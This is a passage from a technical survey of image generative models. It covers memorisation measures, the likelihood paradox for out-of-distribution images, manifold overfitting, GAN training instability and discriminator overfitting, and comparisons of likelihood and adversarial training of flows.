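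They tested the method on variational autoencoders, whose log-probability they had to estimate by sampling. On CIFAR-10, the memorisation scores ranged from about −180 to 900 nats, with a median of 97. In bits per dimension, the range was about −0.08 to 0.42, with a median of 0.05. Some of the most memorised images looked odd, but others looked no different from images with low scores. The memorised images were also not simply improbable outliers under the model. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, more than half of the 5% most memorised images had log-probabilities within the central 90% of the range after the model had trained on them.

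The most useful experiment for anyone who relies on the train–test gap used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. With a learning rate of 0.001, a gap opened between training and test loss. With 0.0001 there was no visible gap, yet the largest memorisation score was still about 80 nats. The image with that score was an extreme outlier when the model trained without it, with a log-probability of about −178. When the model trained with it, its log-probability was −97, about average for that digit. At the higher learning rate, large scores appeared before the gap did, so early stopping would not have prevented them.

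The method has limits besides the computation it requires. It measures a training procedure, not one finished model, and van den Burg and Williams give no general threshold for a worrying score because values aren't comparable between datasets. It can also miss a model's copying of duplicated training images. If a photograph appears twice in the training set, removing one copy usually leaves the other, so the score stays near zero however faithfully the model reproduces the photograph. The scores correlate only weakly with distances between training images and their nearest generated samples, so neither check can replace the other.

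Differentially private training guarantees that adding or removing one training example changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, so no image can have a leave-one-out score above $\varepsilon$. But a low maximum score doesn't show that the training was private.

*Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) applies the same idea to diffusion models. It trained one model on 1,024 ImageNet pictures and another on the same set without the ten that the first had memorised most. The second model memorised a smaller fraction of its data by the end of training, and its loss curved less sharply around its training images throughout training. The paper proposes sharp curvature as a warning sign of memorisation that takes less computation to measure.

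Another check splits the data in half instead of removing single images. Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, trained two networks on subsets of ImageNet with no images in common and found that both gave each image nearly the same log-probability. If either network had memorised its training images, its log-probabilities for those images should have differed from the other network's. Their networks estimate a normalised density by a method related to diffusion, but the test would work for any flow or autoregressive model and needs only two training runs. Agreement doesn't prove that the log-probabilities are right, since two networks with the same architecture could share the same bias.

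### Higher likelihood for images from another dataset

Nalisnick and colleagues used small versions of Glow to test whether a flow gives low likelihood to images unlike its training data, as one might expect. They took a flow trained on CIFAR-10, which contains photographs of animals and vehicles, and measured the likelihood it gave to SVHN, which contains cropped photographs of house numbers. They also tested a flow trained on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small grey pictures of clothing, on MNIST digits.

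| Flow trained on | Its training images | Its test images | Images from the other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.386 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.902 | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) |

In both cases, the images from the other dataset scored about one bit per dimension better than the flow's own training data. The whole distribution of scores shifted, so a few outliers can't explain the difference. Autoregressive models and variational autoencoders behaved the same way, averaging five flows made no difference, and the effect was present throughout training. However, a flow trained on SVHN does not give CIFAR-10 the higher likelihood.

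Simplicity explains the direction. Nalisnick and colleagues approximated the log-density by a quadratic around the average image, which is nearly the same for both datasets. Write $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives of the log-density there, and $\Sigma$ for the covariance of each dataset's pixels. The expected advantage of SVHN is then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\left[H\,(\Sigma_{\text{SVHN}} - \Sigma_{\text{CIFAR}})\right].$$

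For flows that stretch volume equally everywhere, $H$ contributes only negative terms, so the dataset with less variance gets the higher likelihood whatever the weights are. SVHN has less variance in all three colour channels. The approximation is crude, but it correctly predicts that reducing an image's contrast raises its likelihood. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) argues more broadly that an image's complexity has an excessive influence on its likelihood, and corrects for this with an estimate of that complexity. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) traces the effect to the fact that flows largely learn how neighbouring pixels correlate, and house numbers have such correlations too.

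Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, put the explanation into one line. If images come from a distribution $Q$ and the model is $P_\theta$, the expected negative log-likelihood is

$$-\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\log P_\theta(x)] = \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P_\theta) + \mathrm{H}(Q).$$

The entropy $\mathrm{H}(Q)$ is the average number of bits needed to encode an image from $Q$ with a perfect model of $Q$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, is the average number of extra bits needed when the model is wrong. SVHN has such low entropy that the sum of the two can be smaller for SVHN than for CIFAR-10 even when the model fits SVHN much worse.

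We can estimate how much worse from the published scores. A flow trained on SVHN itself scored 2.057 bits per dimension on SVHN test images, so their entropy can't be much above that. The CIFAR-10 flow scored 2.389 on the same images, so it uses at least 0.33 bits per dimension more than necessary, or about 1,000 bits per image. Comparing the two models on the same images therefore gives the sensible answer, and the paradox arises only when we compare one model's scores on different images.

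### Would a perfect model do the same?

Researchers disagree about whether the high scores are an error. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, argue that a region can have high density but low probability. A standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions is densest at the origin, but nearly all of its samples lie about 55 units away, where the log-density is 0.72 bits per dimension lower. House numbers could similarly lie in a dense region so small that the model almost never samples from it. The paper's test therefore flags inputs with unusually high or unusually low likelihood.

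Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, object that this requires house numbers to be possible draws from the CIFAR-10 distribution. If they aren't, a perfect model gives them zero probability, and any high score is an estimation error. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem concede that poor fit may contribute, because in that case a perfect model would have an infinite KL term, which nobody observes. Zhang and colleagues also show that a model can generate good images and have a good held-out likelihood but still make this error.

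The mixture argument shows how small the error can be. Suppose a nearly perfect CIFAR-10 model gave one millionth of its probability to a good model of house numbers (SVHN). Its held-out score on CIFAR-10 would worsen by about a millionth of a nat, and it would produce a house number once in a million samples. Yet SVHN images would score about 2.06 bits per dimension, far better than CIFAR-10 images. Held-out evaluation can barely detect such an error because, as *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) observes, it uses only images from the training distribution.

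*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) explains where the tiny but dense regions come from. Simple images vary in fewer directions, so a model can assign them high density in a region so small that it holds hardly any probability. The paper's detector accepts an image only if its likelihood is high and the model's density extends in enough directions around it. It matched or beat the best earlier methods built on the same flows and diffusion models.

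Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, also raise a more basic objection to using density to judge whether an image belongs to a distribution. They point out that density values depend on how the data are represented. An invertible change of coordinates preserves the probabilities of events but stretches some regions and compresses others, which can reverse the density ranking of two images.

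Work from the last two years hasn't removed the problem. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) fitted Gaussians to a classifier's features of ImageNet images, then deliberately made the fit worse. Detection of out-of-distribution images improved steadily as the fit worsened. Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, restores the expected ordering by perturbing inputs more strongly the less they resemble a stored bank of training images. The correction works even when the flow receives only noise in place of the image, which suggests that it depends mostly on the comparison with the stored images.

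The held-out score is still a fair test of how well a model predicts new images from the same source, and ranking two models on the same images is still valid because the entropy of the data cancels. The train–test gap, however, is only meaningful if both sets are equally difficult. Using SVHN as the held-out set for the CIFAR-10 flow would give a gap of about −1 bit per dimension, which would wrongly suggest that the model generalises to new images better than it fits its training images. A high likelihood for a single image is also not evidence that the model would ever generate it.

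Some variation in likelihood is probably a real property of images. Guth and colleagues found that log-probabilities vary very widely within ImageNet, with sparse images scoring higher than densely textured ones. Two networks that they trained independently gave consistent values.

### Unlimited density on a thin surface

Held-out likelihood can also mislead for continuous models if the data lie on a manifold, a smooth surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it. The surface has no volume, so a density can rise without limit on it and still integrate to one. *Diagnosing and Fixing Manifold Overfitting in Deep Generative Models* (Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues, 2022) describes the resulting failure, manifold overfitting, in which a model concentrates its density on the surface and reaches an arbitrarily high likelihood but still has the wrong distribution along it.

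Their simplest example has a "surface" of two points. The data equal −1 with probability 0.3 and 1 with probability 0.7, and the model is a pair of Gaussians centred on those points with a shared width $\sigma$. As $\sigma$ shrinks to zero, the likelihood goes to infinity whether the Gaussians have the correct weights or weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The wrong weights lower the log-likelihood by a constant 0.58 nats on average, whereas halving $\sigma$ raises it by 0.69 nats. A model with the wrong weights and half the width therefore scores higher than one with the correct weights, and optimising the width can keep improving the score without ever correcting the weights.

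The general theorem covers any smooth distribution on a suitable surface, whether or not it is the true distribution. A sequence of ordinary densities can approach that distribution while growing to infinity at every point of the surface. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues also construct a sequence whose likelihood grows without bound while the model alternates between two distributions without converging.

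Neither the held-out score nor the train–test gap can detect manifold overfitting. In ordinary overfitting, the density spikes at the training images, and held-out images fall between the spikes. In manifold overfitting, the density is concentrated along the whole surface on which the images lie, so held-out images score just as well as training images. More data doesn't help, because the model hasn't memorised any examples. The survey *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) adds that the density may also diverge on a larger surface that merely contains the data.

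The proposed remedy is to reduce each image to a short code with an autoencoder, then fit a likelihood-based model to the codes, which fill their smaller space. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues prove that this recovers the true distribution given unlimited data, enough capacity and an autoencoder that reconstructs the data exactly. In their experiments, adding a flow on the codes of a variational autoencoder improved FID from 300.1 to 52.9 on SVHN and from 257.8 to 175.1 on CIFAR-10, even though the single-step models were larger. Adding Gaussian noise to the single-step model's training data didn't help.

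The evidence is weaker for autoregressive models. One trained directly on noised pixels had a better FID than its two-step counterpart on three of the four datasets, although the paper marks some of its FID scores as unreliable. FID also doesn't distinguish wrong proportions along a surface from other faults.

How far the theorem applies to standard image benchmarks depends on the noise added to the data. Dequantisation spreads each stored image over a cell with nonzero volume, so a properly computed pixel score can't grow without limit. In the two-point example, adding fixed-width noise to the data would make the correct weights optimal again, but their advantage would be only 0.58 nats, or less than 0.0003 bits per dimension on a CIFAR-10 image.

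It is also unclear whether photographs lie on a thin surface. Guth and colleagues measured how many directions of variation their model allows around individual images, and found that the number depended heavily on the image's content and the size of the neighbourhood. Some images could vary in every dimension across a neighbourhood of appreciable size, while others were confined to fewer dimensions even at scales smaller than one step in pixel value. A flow trained with very little noise may therefore risk manifold overfitting around some images but not others.

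## Training each kind of model and reading its curves

When the validation loss of a likelihood-based model falls, the model is getting better at predicting new images. A GAN's loss curves can't be interpreted so simply, because each network's loss depends on the current state of the other.

### The minimax game and its moving loss

In the original GAN, the generator $G$ and the discriminator $D$ share one objective,

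$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))],$$

where $x$ is a real image, $z$ is a random code and $D(x)$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that $x$ is real. Each round of training has two steps. The program first draws a batch of training images and a batch of generated ones, and adjusts the discriminator's weights to raise the objective. It then draws fresh codes and adjusts the generator's weights to lower the objective. To do so, it works out how each generated pixel should change to make the discriminator's output rise, and passes that gradient back into the generator. The generator never receives a training image, so everything it learns about them comes through this gradient.

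Write $p$ for the distribution of real images and $q$ for the generator's. Against a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator outputs $p(x)/(p(x)+q(x))$, and the objective then equals

$$2\,\mathrm{JS}(p, q) - \log 4.$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS) is zero when the distributions match and $\log 2$ when they don't overlap at all. The discriminator's loss is the objective with its sign reversed, so with the best discriminator it is 1.386 for a perfect generator and zero for one whose images can always be told apart from real ones. But an untrained discriminator that outputs one half for every image also has a loss of 1.386, however bad the images are, so this value alone doesn't show that the generator is good.

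The generator's loss is just as ambiguous. Suppose the discriminator improves and its output for a typical generated image drops from 0.5 to 0.1. The usual generator loss, $-\log D(G(z))$, then rises from 0.69 to 2.30 even though the generator's weights haven't changed.

In *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018) took a saved version of BigGAN, their large ImageNet model, from shortly before its training failed, and froze one network while the other kept learning. The discriminator's loss fell slowly towards zero when they froze the generator, but rose above 300 when they froze the discriminator, compared with a normal range of 0 to 3. In the second case the generator had collapsed, even though it was doing extremely well on its training objective.

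### Vanishing gradients, oscillation and collapse

The generator's gradients vanish when the discriminator becomes much better than the generator. If $D(G(z))$ is 0.001, the slope of $\log(1 - D(G(z)))$ with respect to the discriminator's raw output has a magnitude of only 0.001, so the generator barely changes when it most needs to improve. Training the generator to raise $\log D(G(z))$ instead gives a slope of 0.999. *Generative Models* (2026) describes this change as widely adopted. It also covers the least-squares GAN, which replaces the probability with an unrestricted output and a squared error.

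Neither change helps if the discriminator's output is flat around the generated images. If every real image sits at the point 0 and every generated image at the point $\theta$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is $\log 2$ for any nonzero $\theta$, so it provides no direction for improving the generator. The Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, is $|\theta|$ and shrinks steadily as the generated images approach the real ones. *On the Tradeoffs of On-Device Generative Models in Federated Predictive Maintenance Systems* (2026) explains that the Wasserstein GAN replaces the Jensen–Shannon divergence with the Wasserstein distance but adds a constraint: the discriminator, now called a critic, must be 1-Lipschitz, meaning that its output may differ between two images by no more than the distance between them.

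Two common methods approximate the constraint. A gradient penalty raises the critic's loss whenever its slope differs from 1 at points between real and generated images. Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by an estimate of its largest singular value, the greatest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector, so no layer can magnify differences by a factor of much more than one. With a well-trained critic, the Wasserstein loss tracks progress better than the original loss. However, it measures the distance to the training images, so a generator that reproduced them would bring the loss to zero.

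Oscillation can occur even when the gradients are healthy. Keep the real images at 0 and the generated ones at $\theta$, and let the critic be a straight line with slope $\psi$. It raises $-\psi\theta$ while the generator lowers it. With a learning rate $h$ and simultaneous updates,

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + h\psi, \qquad \psi \leftarrow \psi - h\theta.$$

Each round multiplies $\theta^2 + \psi^2$ by $1 + h^2$, so $\theta$ and $\psi$ circle the solution at (0, 0) and slowly drift outwards. At $h = 0.1$, they are twelve times as far from the solution after 500 rounds as they were at the start, while the loss swings between positive and negative by a growing amount.

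The $R_1$ penalty on the critic's slope at real images turns the outward spiral into an inward one. It subtracts $h\gamma\psi$ from $\psi$ in each round, and with $\gamma = 1$ the distance to the solution shrinks by about 5% per round. The Wasserstein penalty doesn't have this effect because it pulls the slope towards 1 instead of 0, so the critic keeps pushing the generator away even after it reaches the solution. *Self-Distilling Generative Adversarial Networks* (2026) damps the generator instead, by penalising its distance from a running average of its past weights, and proves that any positive penalty makes this toy game converge near its solution.

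"Collapse" has two meanings. Mode collapse is a loss of variety, and *Generative Models* gives the example of a GAN for handwritten digits that produces only the digit 8. Training collapse is a sudden breakdown of training, in which Brock and colleagues saw sample quality fall from its best to its worst within a few hundred steps. Their baseline ran for a million steps at a batch size of 256. Raising the batch size to 2,048 gave much better images but led to collapse after 732,000 steps. Making the layers 50% wider improved the images again, but training then collapsed at about 295,000 steps.

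Brock and colleagues couldn't find a reliable warning sign of training collapse. The largest singular values in some of the generator's layers grew throughout training and exploded at collapse, but no fixed threshold predicted when this would happen, and holding those values down didn't prevent it. The model collapsed even though it used spectral normalisation in both networks. An $R_1$ penalty at the recommended strength did stop the collapse, but it cut the Inception Score by 45%. Training with the Wasserstein loss stayed stable for only a few thousand steps. They therefore let training collapse and reported results from the version saved just before.

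### What BigGAN's discriminator had memorised

The discriminator's loss in BigGAN approached zero during training and then jumped at collapse, which led Brock and colleagues to suspect that the discriminator was memorising. To test this, they took discriminators from models that hadn't yet collapsed and ran them on real ImageNet photographs. The discriminators classified more than 98% of the training images as real, but only 50–55% of the validation images. No form of regularisation they tried changed this.

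The evidence of overfitting is the gap of more than 40 percentage points between the training and validation figures, since both sets of photographs come from the same source. A low validation figure alone would not be enough, because in the ideal game the discriminator ends up outputting one half for every image and would do no better than chance on real ones.

Brock and colleagues weren't worried by this, because they thought a discriminator only needs to distil the training data into a useful signal for the generator, not to generalise. They did suggest that memorisation might explain some of the instability. Once a discriminator confidently classifies all the real images correctly, it gets no gradient from them. Only generated images then adjust its weights, and they push its outputs down until it suddenly misclassifies many real images. But fixes based on this explanation, such as a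 smaller discriminator or dropout, made the results worse.

The training data had a clearer effect. The same kind of model trained for hundreds of thousands of steps without collapsing on 292 million images from JFT-300M, a much larger collection.

BigGAN's discriminator memorised the training set, but its near-zero loss is, if anything, evidence that the generator did not copy that set. If the generator had reproduced the training set exactly, the discriminator would have received the same pictures labelled both real and generated, and could not have done better than chance. Instead, it classified nearly all real and generated images correctly. The generator could still have produced near-copies with small flaws that the discriminator detected, or exact copies of a few photographs. Brock and colleagues also compared samples with their nearest training images and found them visibly different,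 which is further evidence against copying, but only for the samples they checked.

### Overfitting on small datasets

Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2020), in *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, studied the problem by training StyleGAN2, a GAN, on subsets of a collection of 70,000 face photographs. Every run began in the same way, with FID, a score that compares generated and real images in a classifier's feature space, improving at first and then getting worse. This happened sooner with smaller subsets. FID began to worsen when the discriminator's outputs for training images and generated images no longer overlapped enough. Meanwhile, its outputs for held-out photographs drifted towards those for generated images.

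This suggested two indicators of overfitting. Write $D_{\text{train}}$, $D_{\text{val}}$ and $D_{\text{gen}}$ for the discriminator's raw outputs on training, validation and generated images, which are positive when it considers an image real. Then

$$r_v = \frac{\mathbb{E}[D_{\text{train}}] - \mathbb{E}[D_{\text{val}}]}{\mathbb{E}[D_{\text{train}}] - \mathbb{E}[D_{\text{gen}}]}, \qquad r_t = \mathbb{E}[\operatorname{sign}(D_{\text{train}})].$$

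Both are 0 when there is no overfitting and 1 when overfitting is complete. For example, if the mean outputs are 2 for training images, −1 for validation images and −2 for generated images, $r_v$ is 3/4, and the discriminator scores validation images much closer to generated images than to training images.

The second indicator, $r_t$, needs no validation set, which is useful when images are scarce. A value of 0.6 means that 80% of the training images get a positive output. BigGAN's 98% would correspond to 0.96. But $r_t$ also rises when the generator is bad. A discriminator that correctly recognises every real photograph, including those it wasn't trained on, has an $r_t$ of 1 and an $r_v$ near 0. To diagnose overfitting, and not just control it, it is therefore better to hold out some images and compute $r_v$.

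Karras and colleagues used $r_t$ to control augmentation. Their method, adaptive discriminator augmentation, randomly flips, rotates, shifts or recolours every image that the discriminator receives, real or generated. Each transformation applies with probability $p$. Every four batches, the program raises $p$ slightly if $r_t$ is above 0.6 and lowers it otherwise. The generator could learn to produce rotated faces, but as long as many images remain upright, it can match the augmented photographs only by producing upright faces. In practice, the generated faces stayed upright when $p$ was below about 0.8.

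The results below are for models trained from scratch. They are Kernel Inception Distances multiplied by 1,000, and lower is better. This metric is related to FID but isn't biased on small datasets.

| Dataset | Training images | Without augmentation | With adaptive augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces from artworks | 1,336 | 35.66 | 2.41 |
| Breast cancer tissue | 1,944 | 89.76 | 2.88 |
| Dogs | 4,739 | 9.62 | 1.16 |
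| Wild animals | 4,738 | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| Cats | 5,153 | 1.54 | 0.66 |

Other things matter besides the number of images. The three animal datasets are almost the same size, but dogs were far harder without augmentation. Even CIFAR-10, with 50,000 images, was small enough for augmentation to help. Augmentation halved the average FID from 6.96 to 3.49, and further tuning brought it to 2.42, against a previous record of 5.59. But every kind of augmentation made the results worse on the full set of faces and their mirror images, 140,000 in all.

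In these experiments, Karras and colleagues also found that as the discriminator overfitted, the gradients it gave the generator became very simple over time, as if it depended on only a handful of features, and the generator was free to produce nonsense in every other respect. *Deceive D* (2021) also attributes poor images and unstable training on small datasets to the discriminator.

Karras and colleagues calculated the FID of a hypothetical generator that replays its training subset. With 1,000 faces, the GAN trained with augmentation matched that score, and the GAN trained without it did much worse. If discriminator overfitting had made the unaugmented GAN copy its training set, its FID should have moved towards the replay score instead of away from it. The comparison doesn't show whether the augmented GAN copied, because at this dataset size FID can't be used to distinguish a good generator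 from a replay.

### One objective for both datasets

A flow or autoregressive model has no second network to complicate its curves. The same loss function applies to training and validation images and stays fixed throughout training, so scores from step 10,000 and step 200,000 are directly comparable. This makes early stopping simple. The training program scores the validation images at regular intervals, keeps the best weights so far, and stops when several evaluations in a row bring no improvement. "Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis" also uses an early version of its model, BigGAN, but to avoid a breakdown in training, not in response to a measured loss of generalisation.

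Early stopping limits average overfitting but not necessarily the memorisation of individual images, which can begin before a gap appears.

The transformer flow Jet shows how informative the validation curve can be. Kolesnikov and colleagues trained many versions of it on ImageNet-1k, a standard set of 1.2 million photographs, and on ImageNet-21k, more than ten times larger. The scores below are in bits per dimension at 32 by 32 pixels, for flows with 64 coupling layers. Depth is the number of transformer blocks in each coupling layer, and width is the size of their internal vectors.

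| Training data and width | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k, width 256 | 4.12 | 3.99 | 3.96 | 3.94 | 3.93 |
| ImageNet-1k, width 768 | 4.04 | 4.02 | 4.11 | 4.18 | 4.28 |
| ImageNet-21k, width 768 | 3.72 | 3.61 | 3.57 | 3.55 | 3.54 |

On the smaller dataset, the wide flow gets worse with every block after the second and ends up much worse than a flow a third as wide. On the larger dataset, the same architecture improves with each increase in depth. Because the images differ, only the trend in the last row can be compared with the other rows, not the levels. Overfitting was milder at 64 by 64 pixels, where the wide flow went from 3.68 at depth 2 to 3.75 at depth 6.

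The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because training made 200 passes over ImageNet-1k and only 50 over ImageNet-21k, so each photograph in the smaller set came up four times as often. But training on the larger set still used more than twice as many examples in total, so shorter training doesn't explain the absence of overfitting there. Kolesnikov and colleagues conclude that adding data is a better way to prevent overfitting than constraining the model, since unlabelled photographs are plentiful. That agrees with BigGAN's stability on JFT-300M. In both families a large network memorises a small dataset, but in a GAN that network is the discriminator, which most users discard after training.

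Later flows also take precautions against overfitting. *JetFormer* (2024), which combines Jet with an autoregressive transformer, trains for 500 passes over ImageNet and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to the flow's codes. The noise was partly inspired by a similar model, in which such randomness might have a regularising effect.

### What exact likelihoods cost

A flow has a stable training objective, but its layers must be invertible, so none of them can discard information. A flow for 256-by-256 colour images therefore has to carry all 196,608 values through to the end, whereas a GAN's generator can start from a code of 64 numbers. Kingma and Dhariwal had so little memory to spare on large images that each processor handled only one image at a time. Batch normalisation is too noisy with such small batches, so they designed a replacement. However, invertibility also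 lets a program recompute the intermediate results from the output instead of storing them, so in principle memory use needn't grow with depth.

Stacking many coupling layers increases computation. The largest version of Jet in the main results has 64 coupling layers with six transformer blocks each, or 384 blocks in total.

The main drawback of autoregressive models is that they sample sequentially. A model that predicts one colour value at a time needs 196,608 passes through the network to generate a 256-by-256 image, whereas a GAN needs one. Working on compressed latents helps, but STARFlow still needs 1,024 sequential steps, each with two network evaluations.

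Likelihood training can fail too, but unlike with a GAN, a failed run is obvious from its score. When Kolesnikov and colleagues replaced Jet's transformers with convolutional networks, three of the deepest configurations finished at around 6 bits per dimension, while similar ones reached about 3.8. They also found one of Glow's normalisation layers highly unstable when used on its own.

### Are GANs inherently hard to train?

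Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, argue that they aren't, and that the original loss is to blame. It asks the discriminator only to separate real images from generated ones, which a single boundary can often achieve. The generator can then satisfy the loss by moving all its samples just across that boundary, even if they end up in one place. Their model, R3GAN, uses a relativistic loss, which compares each generated image with a real one:

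$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + e^{-(D(x) - D(G(z)))}\right)\right] + \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla D(x)\|^2 + \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla D(G(z))\|^2.$$

The discriminator lowers the first term by scoring each real image above the generated image paired with it. This in effect keeps a boundary near every real image. The other two terms are $R_1$ and its counterpart $R_2$, which penalises the discriminator's slope at generated images.

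Huang and colleagues tested the parts separately on StackedMNIST, a dataset with 1,000 equally common kinds of image. A classifier counts how many kinds the generator produces, and the KL divergence measures how uneven their proportions are.

| Loss | Kinds produced | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Relativistic, $R_1$ and $R_2$ | 1,000 | 0.078 |
| Original, $R_1$ and $R_2$ | 693 | 0.927 |
| Relativistic, $R_1$ only | training diverged | – |
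| Original, $R_1$ only | training diverged | – |

The two penalties stabilise training, while the variety comes from the relativistic comparison. Training can fail with $R_1$ alone even though, in theory, either penalty is enough for convergence. The proof applies only near the solution, and the networks are far from it early in training. Huang and colleagues connect the failures to earlier findings that a discriminator with only $R_1$ can memorise the real images while its gradients explode on generated ones.

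With a stable loss in place, Huang and colleagues removed StyleGAN2's special tricks. On faces at 256 by 256 pixels, with a short training schedule, this worsened FID from 7.52 to 12.46. The new loss lowered it only to 11.65, and a modern network design then lowered it to 7.05. The better loss therefore mattered mainly because it allowed a better architecture. After full training, R3GAN scored 2.75 against StyleGAN2's 3.78. It still needed a low learning rate, no momentum and no normalisation layers, and training often failed without these settings. Huang and colleagues had not tested it on ImageNet above 64 by 64 pixels. *When Does Adversarial Refinement Help?* (2026) reports a negative result from adapting the recipe to fill gaps in time series.

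Hyun, Lee and Heo (2025), in *Scalable GANs with Transformers*, tested whether transformer GANs stay stable as they get larger. Their models, called GAT, use an approximation of R3GAN's loss. Diffusion transformers can be enlarged without changing the training settings, but doing this with GAT often made training diverge, because wider networks change their outputs more per step at the same learning rate. Making the learning rate inversely proportional to the width was enough to train all four sizes. The largest reached an FID of 2.18 on 256-by-256 ImageNet after 60 passes over the data.

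Even that rule may have been specific to the design. In *Cross-scale Aligned Supervision for Training GANs* (Hyun, Lee and Heo, 2026), the same researchers noticed that the generator's intermediate images often bore little resemblance to its final one, and added a loss that aligns them. The resulting model, CAT, scaled to 960 million parameters without a change in learning rate and with a discriminator of only 96 million parameters, and improved FID to 1.56.

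This is good evidence that instability comes from particular losses and architectures, not from adversarial training as such. Kingma and Dhariwal's complaint about optimisation was fair in 2018 but is much weaker now. These models do get help from pretrained networks. They generate an autoencoder's latents, and GAT's discriminator also learns to match a vision network's features. Their stability also doesn't address the separate complaint about assessing generalisation. CAT's FID uses the ImageNet training set as its reference, so a generator that reproduced that set would score even better.

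## The same network trained by likelihood and adversarially

Flows and GANs differ in both architecture and training, so comparing a typical flow with a typical GAN can't show whether architecture or training causes a difference in coverage. But adversarial training needs only samples from the generator, and a flow can supply those. Two research groups therefore each trained the same invertible network twice, once for likelihood and once against a critic, and computed its exact density in both cases.

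### The cost of a missing mode

Suppose that half of all real images show cats and half show dogs, and that a model generates perfect cats but no dogs. Maximum likelihood minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) from the data distribution $p$ to the model's distribution $q$. Treating cats and dogs as two outcomes,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \tfrac12 \log\frac{1/2}{1} + \tfrac12 \log\frac{1/2}{0} = \infty.$$

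The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which the original GAN approximately minimises, compares $p$ and $q$ with their average $m$ instead of with each other. Here $m$ is three quarters cats and one quarter dogs, so

$$\mathrm{JS}(p, q) = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, m) = \tfrac12(0.144) + \tfrac12(0.288) \approx 0.22 \text{ nats}.$$

Generating no dogs at all worsens the score by less than a third of the maximum, 0.69 nats. The table compares this model with two others.

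| Model | KL divergence (nats) | Jensen–Shannon divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Only cats | infinite | 0.22 |
| Cats, plus one dog per million samples | 6.21 | 0.22 |
| Equal numbers of cats and dogs, but half of all samples are junk | 0.69 | 0.22 |

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the same whether the model omits half of the data or fills half of its output with junk. The KL divergence penalises junk far less than omissions. A model too limited to fit the data exactly should therefore cover all the data under maximum likelihood, but may cover only part of it under the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Theis and colleagues found this when they fitted a single isotropic Gaussian to data from a mixture of Gaussians. The KL fit covered all the data and much empty space, while the Jensen–Shannon fit matched one mode well and missed the rest.

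The choice of divergence is probably not the main reason why real GANs drop modes. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), an introduction to GANs, points out that GANs trained to minimise an approximation of the KL divergence still produce sharp samples from a small number of modes. GANs also often cover fewer modes than their networks have the capacity for, which neither divergence favours. The tutorial concludes that the training procedure causes the problem.

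Both experiments on invertible networks used the Wasserstein distance, which stays finite when a model misses a mode. For the model that generates only cats, it is half the distance between cats and dogs, since half of the probability has to move that far. *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) argues that training the critic to its optimum makes mode collapse impossible, because collapse happens when the generator concentrates on the images that a fixed discriminator scores highest. In practice, the critic gets only a few updates per generator step and is never quite optimal.

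A flow's density is above zero everywhere, so it can't make its KL divergence infinite by omitting dogs altogether. But it could give dogs a total probability of $10^{-1000}$ and never generate one in practice. On images the size of CIFAR-10's, that would add about 0.54 bits per dimension to the divergence. Full support is therefore a much weaker property than giving every kind of image a useful amount of probability.

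In the Glow paper, Kingma and Dhariwal cite one of the two experiments, Flow-GAN, for their claim that GANs generally lack full support over the data. But Flow-GAN's generator is invertible, so it has full support in the formal sense no matter how it is trained. The experiment found that adversarial training left extremely little density at real images. Most GANs do lack formal support, but simply because their codes have fewer dimensions than the image.

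### Flow-GAN

Grover, Dhar and Ermon (2018), in *Flow-GAN*, used two early flows as generators. For MNIST digits they chose NICE, whose coupling layers only shift values, with a single scaling layer at the end. For CIFAR-10 they chose Real NVP, whose coupling layers both shift and scale. Likelihood training uses the flow alone. Adversarial training adds a convolutional critic and minimises an approximate Wasserstein distance with a gradient penalty. A hybrid objective combines the two:

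$$\min_G \max_D \; V(G, D) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x}[\log p_G(x)],$$

where $V$ is the adversarial objective and $p_G$ is the flow's density. Setting $\lambda$ to zero gives purely adversarial training, and a very large $\lambda$ approaches maximum likelihood.

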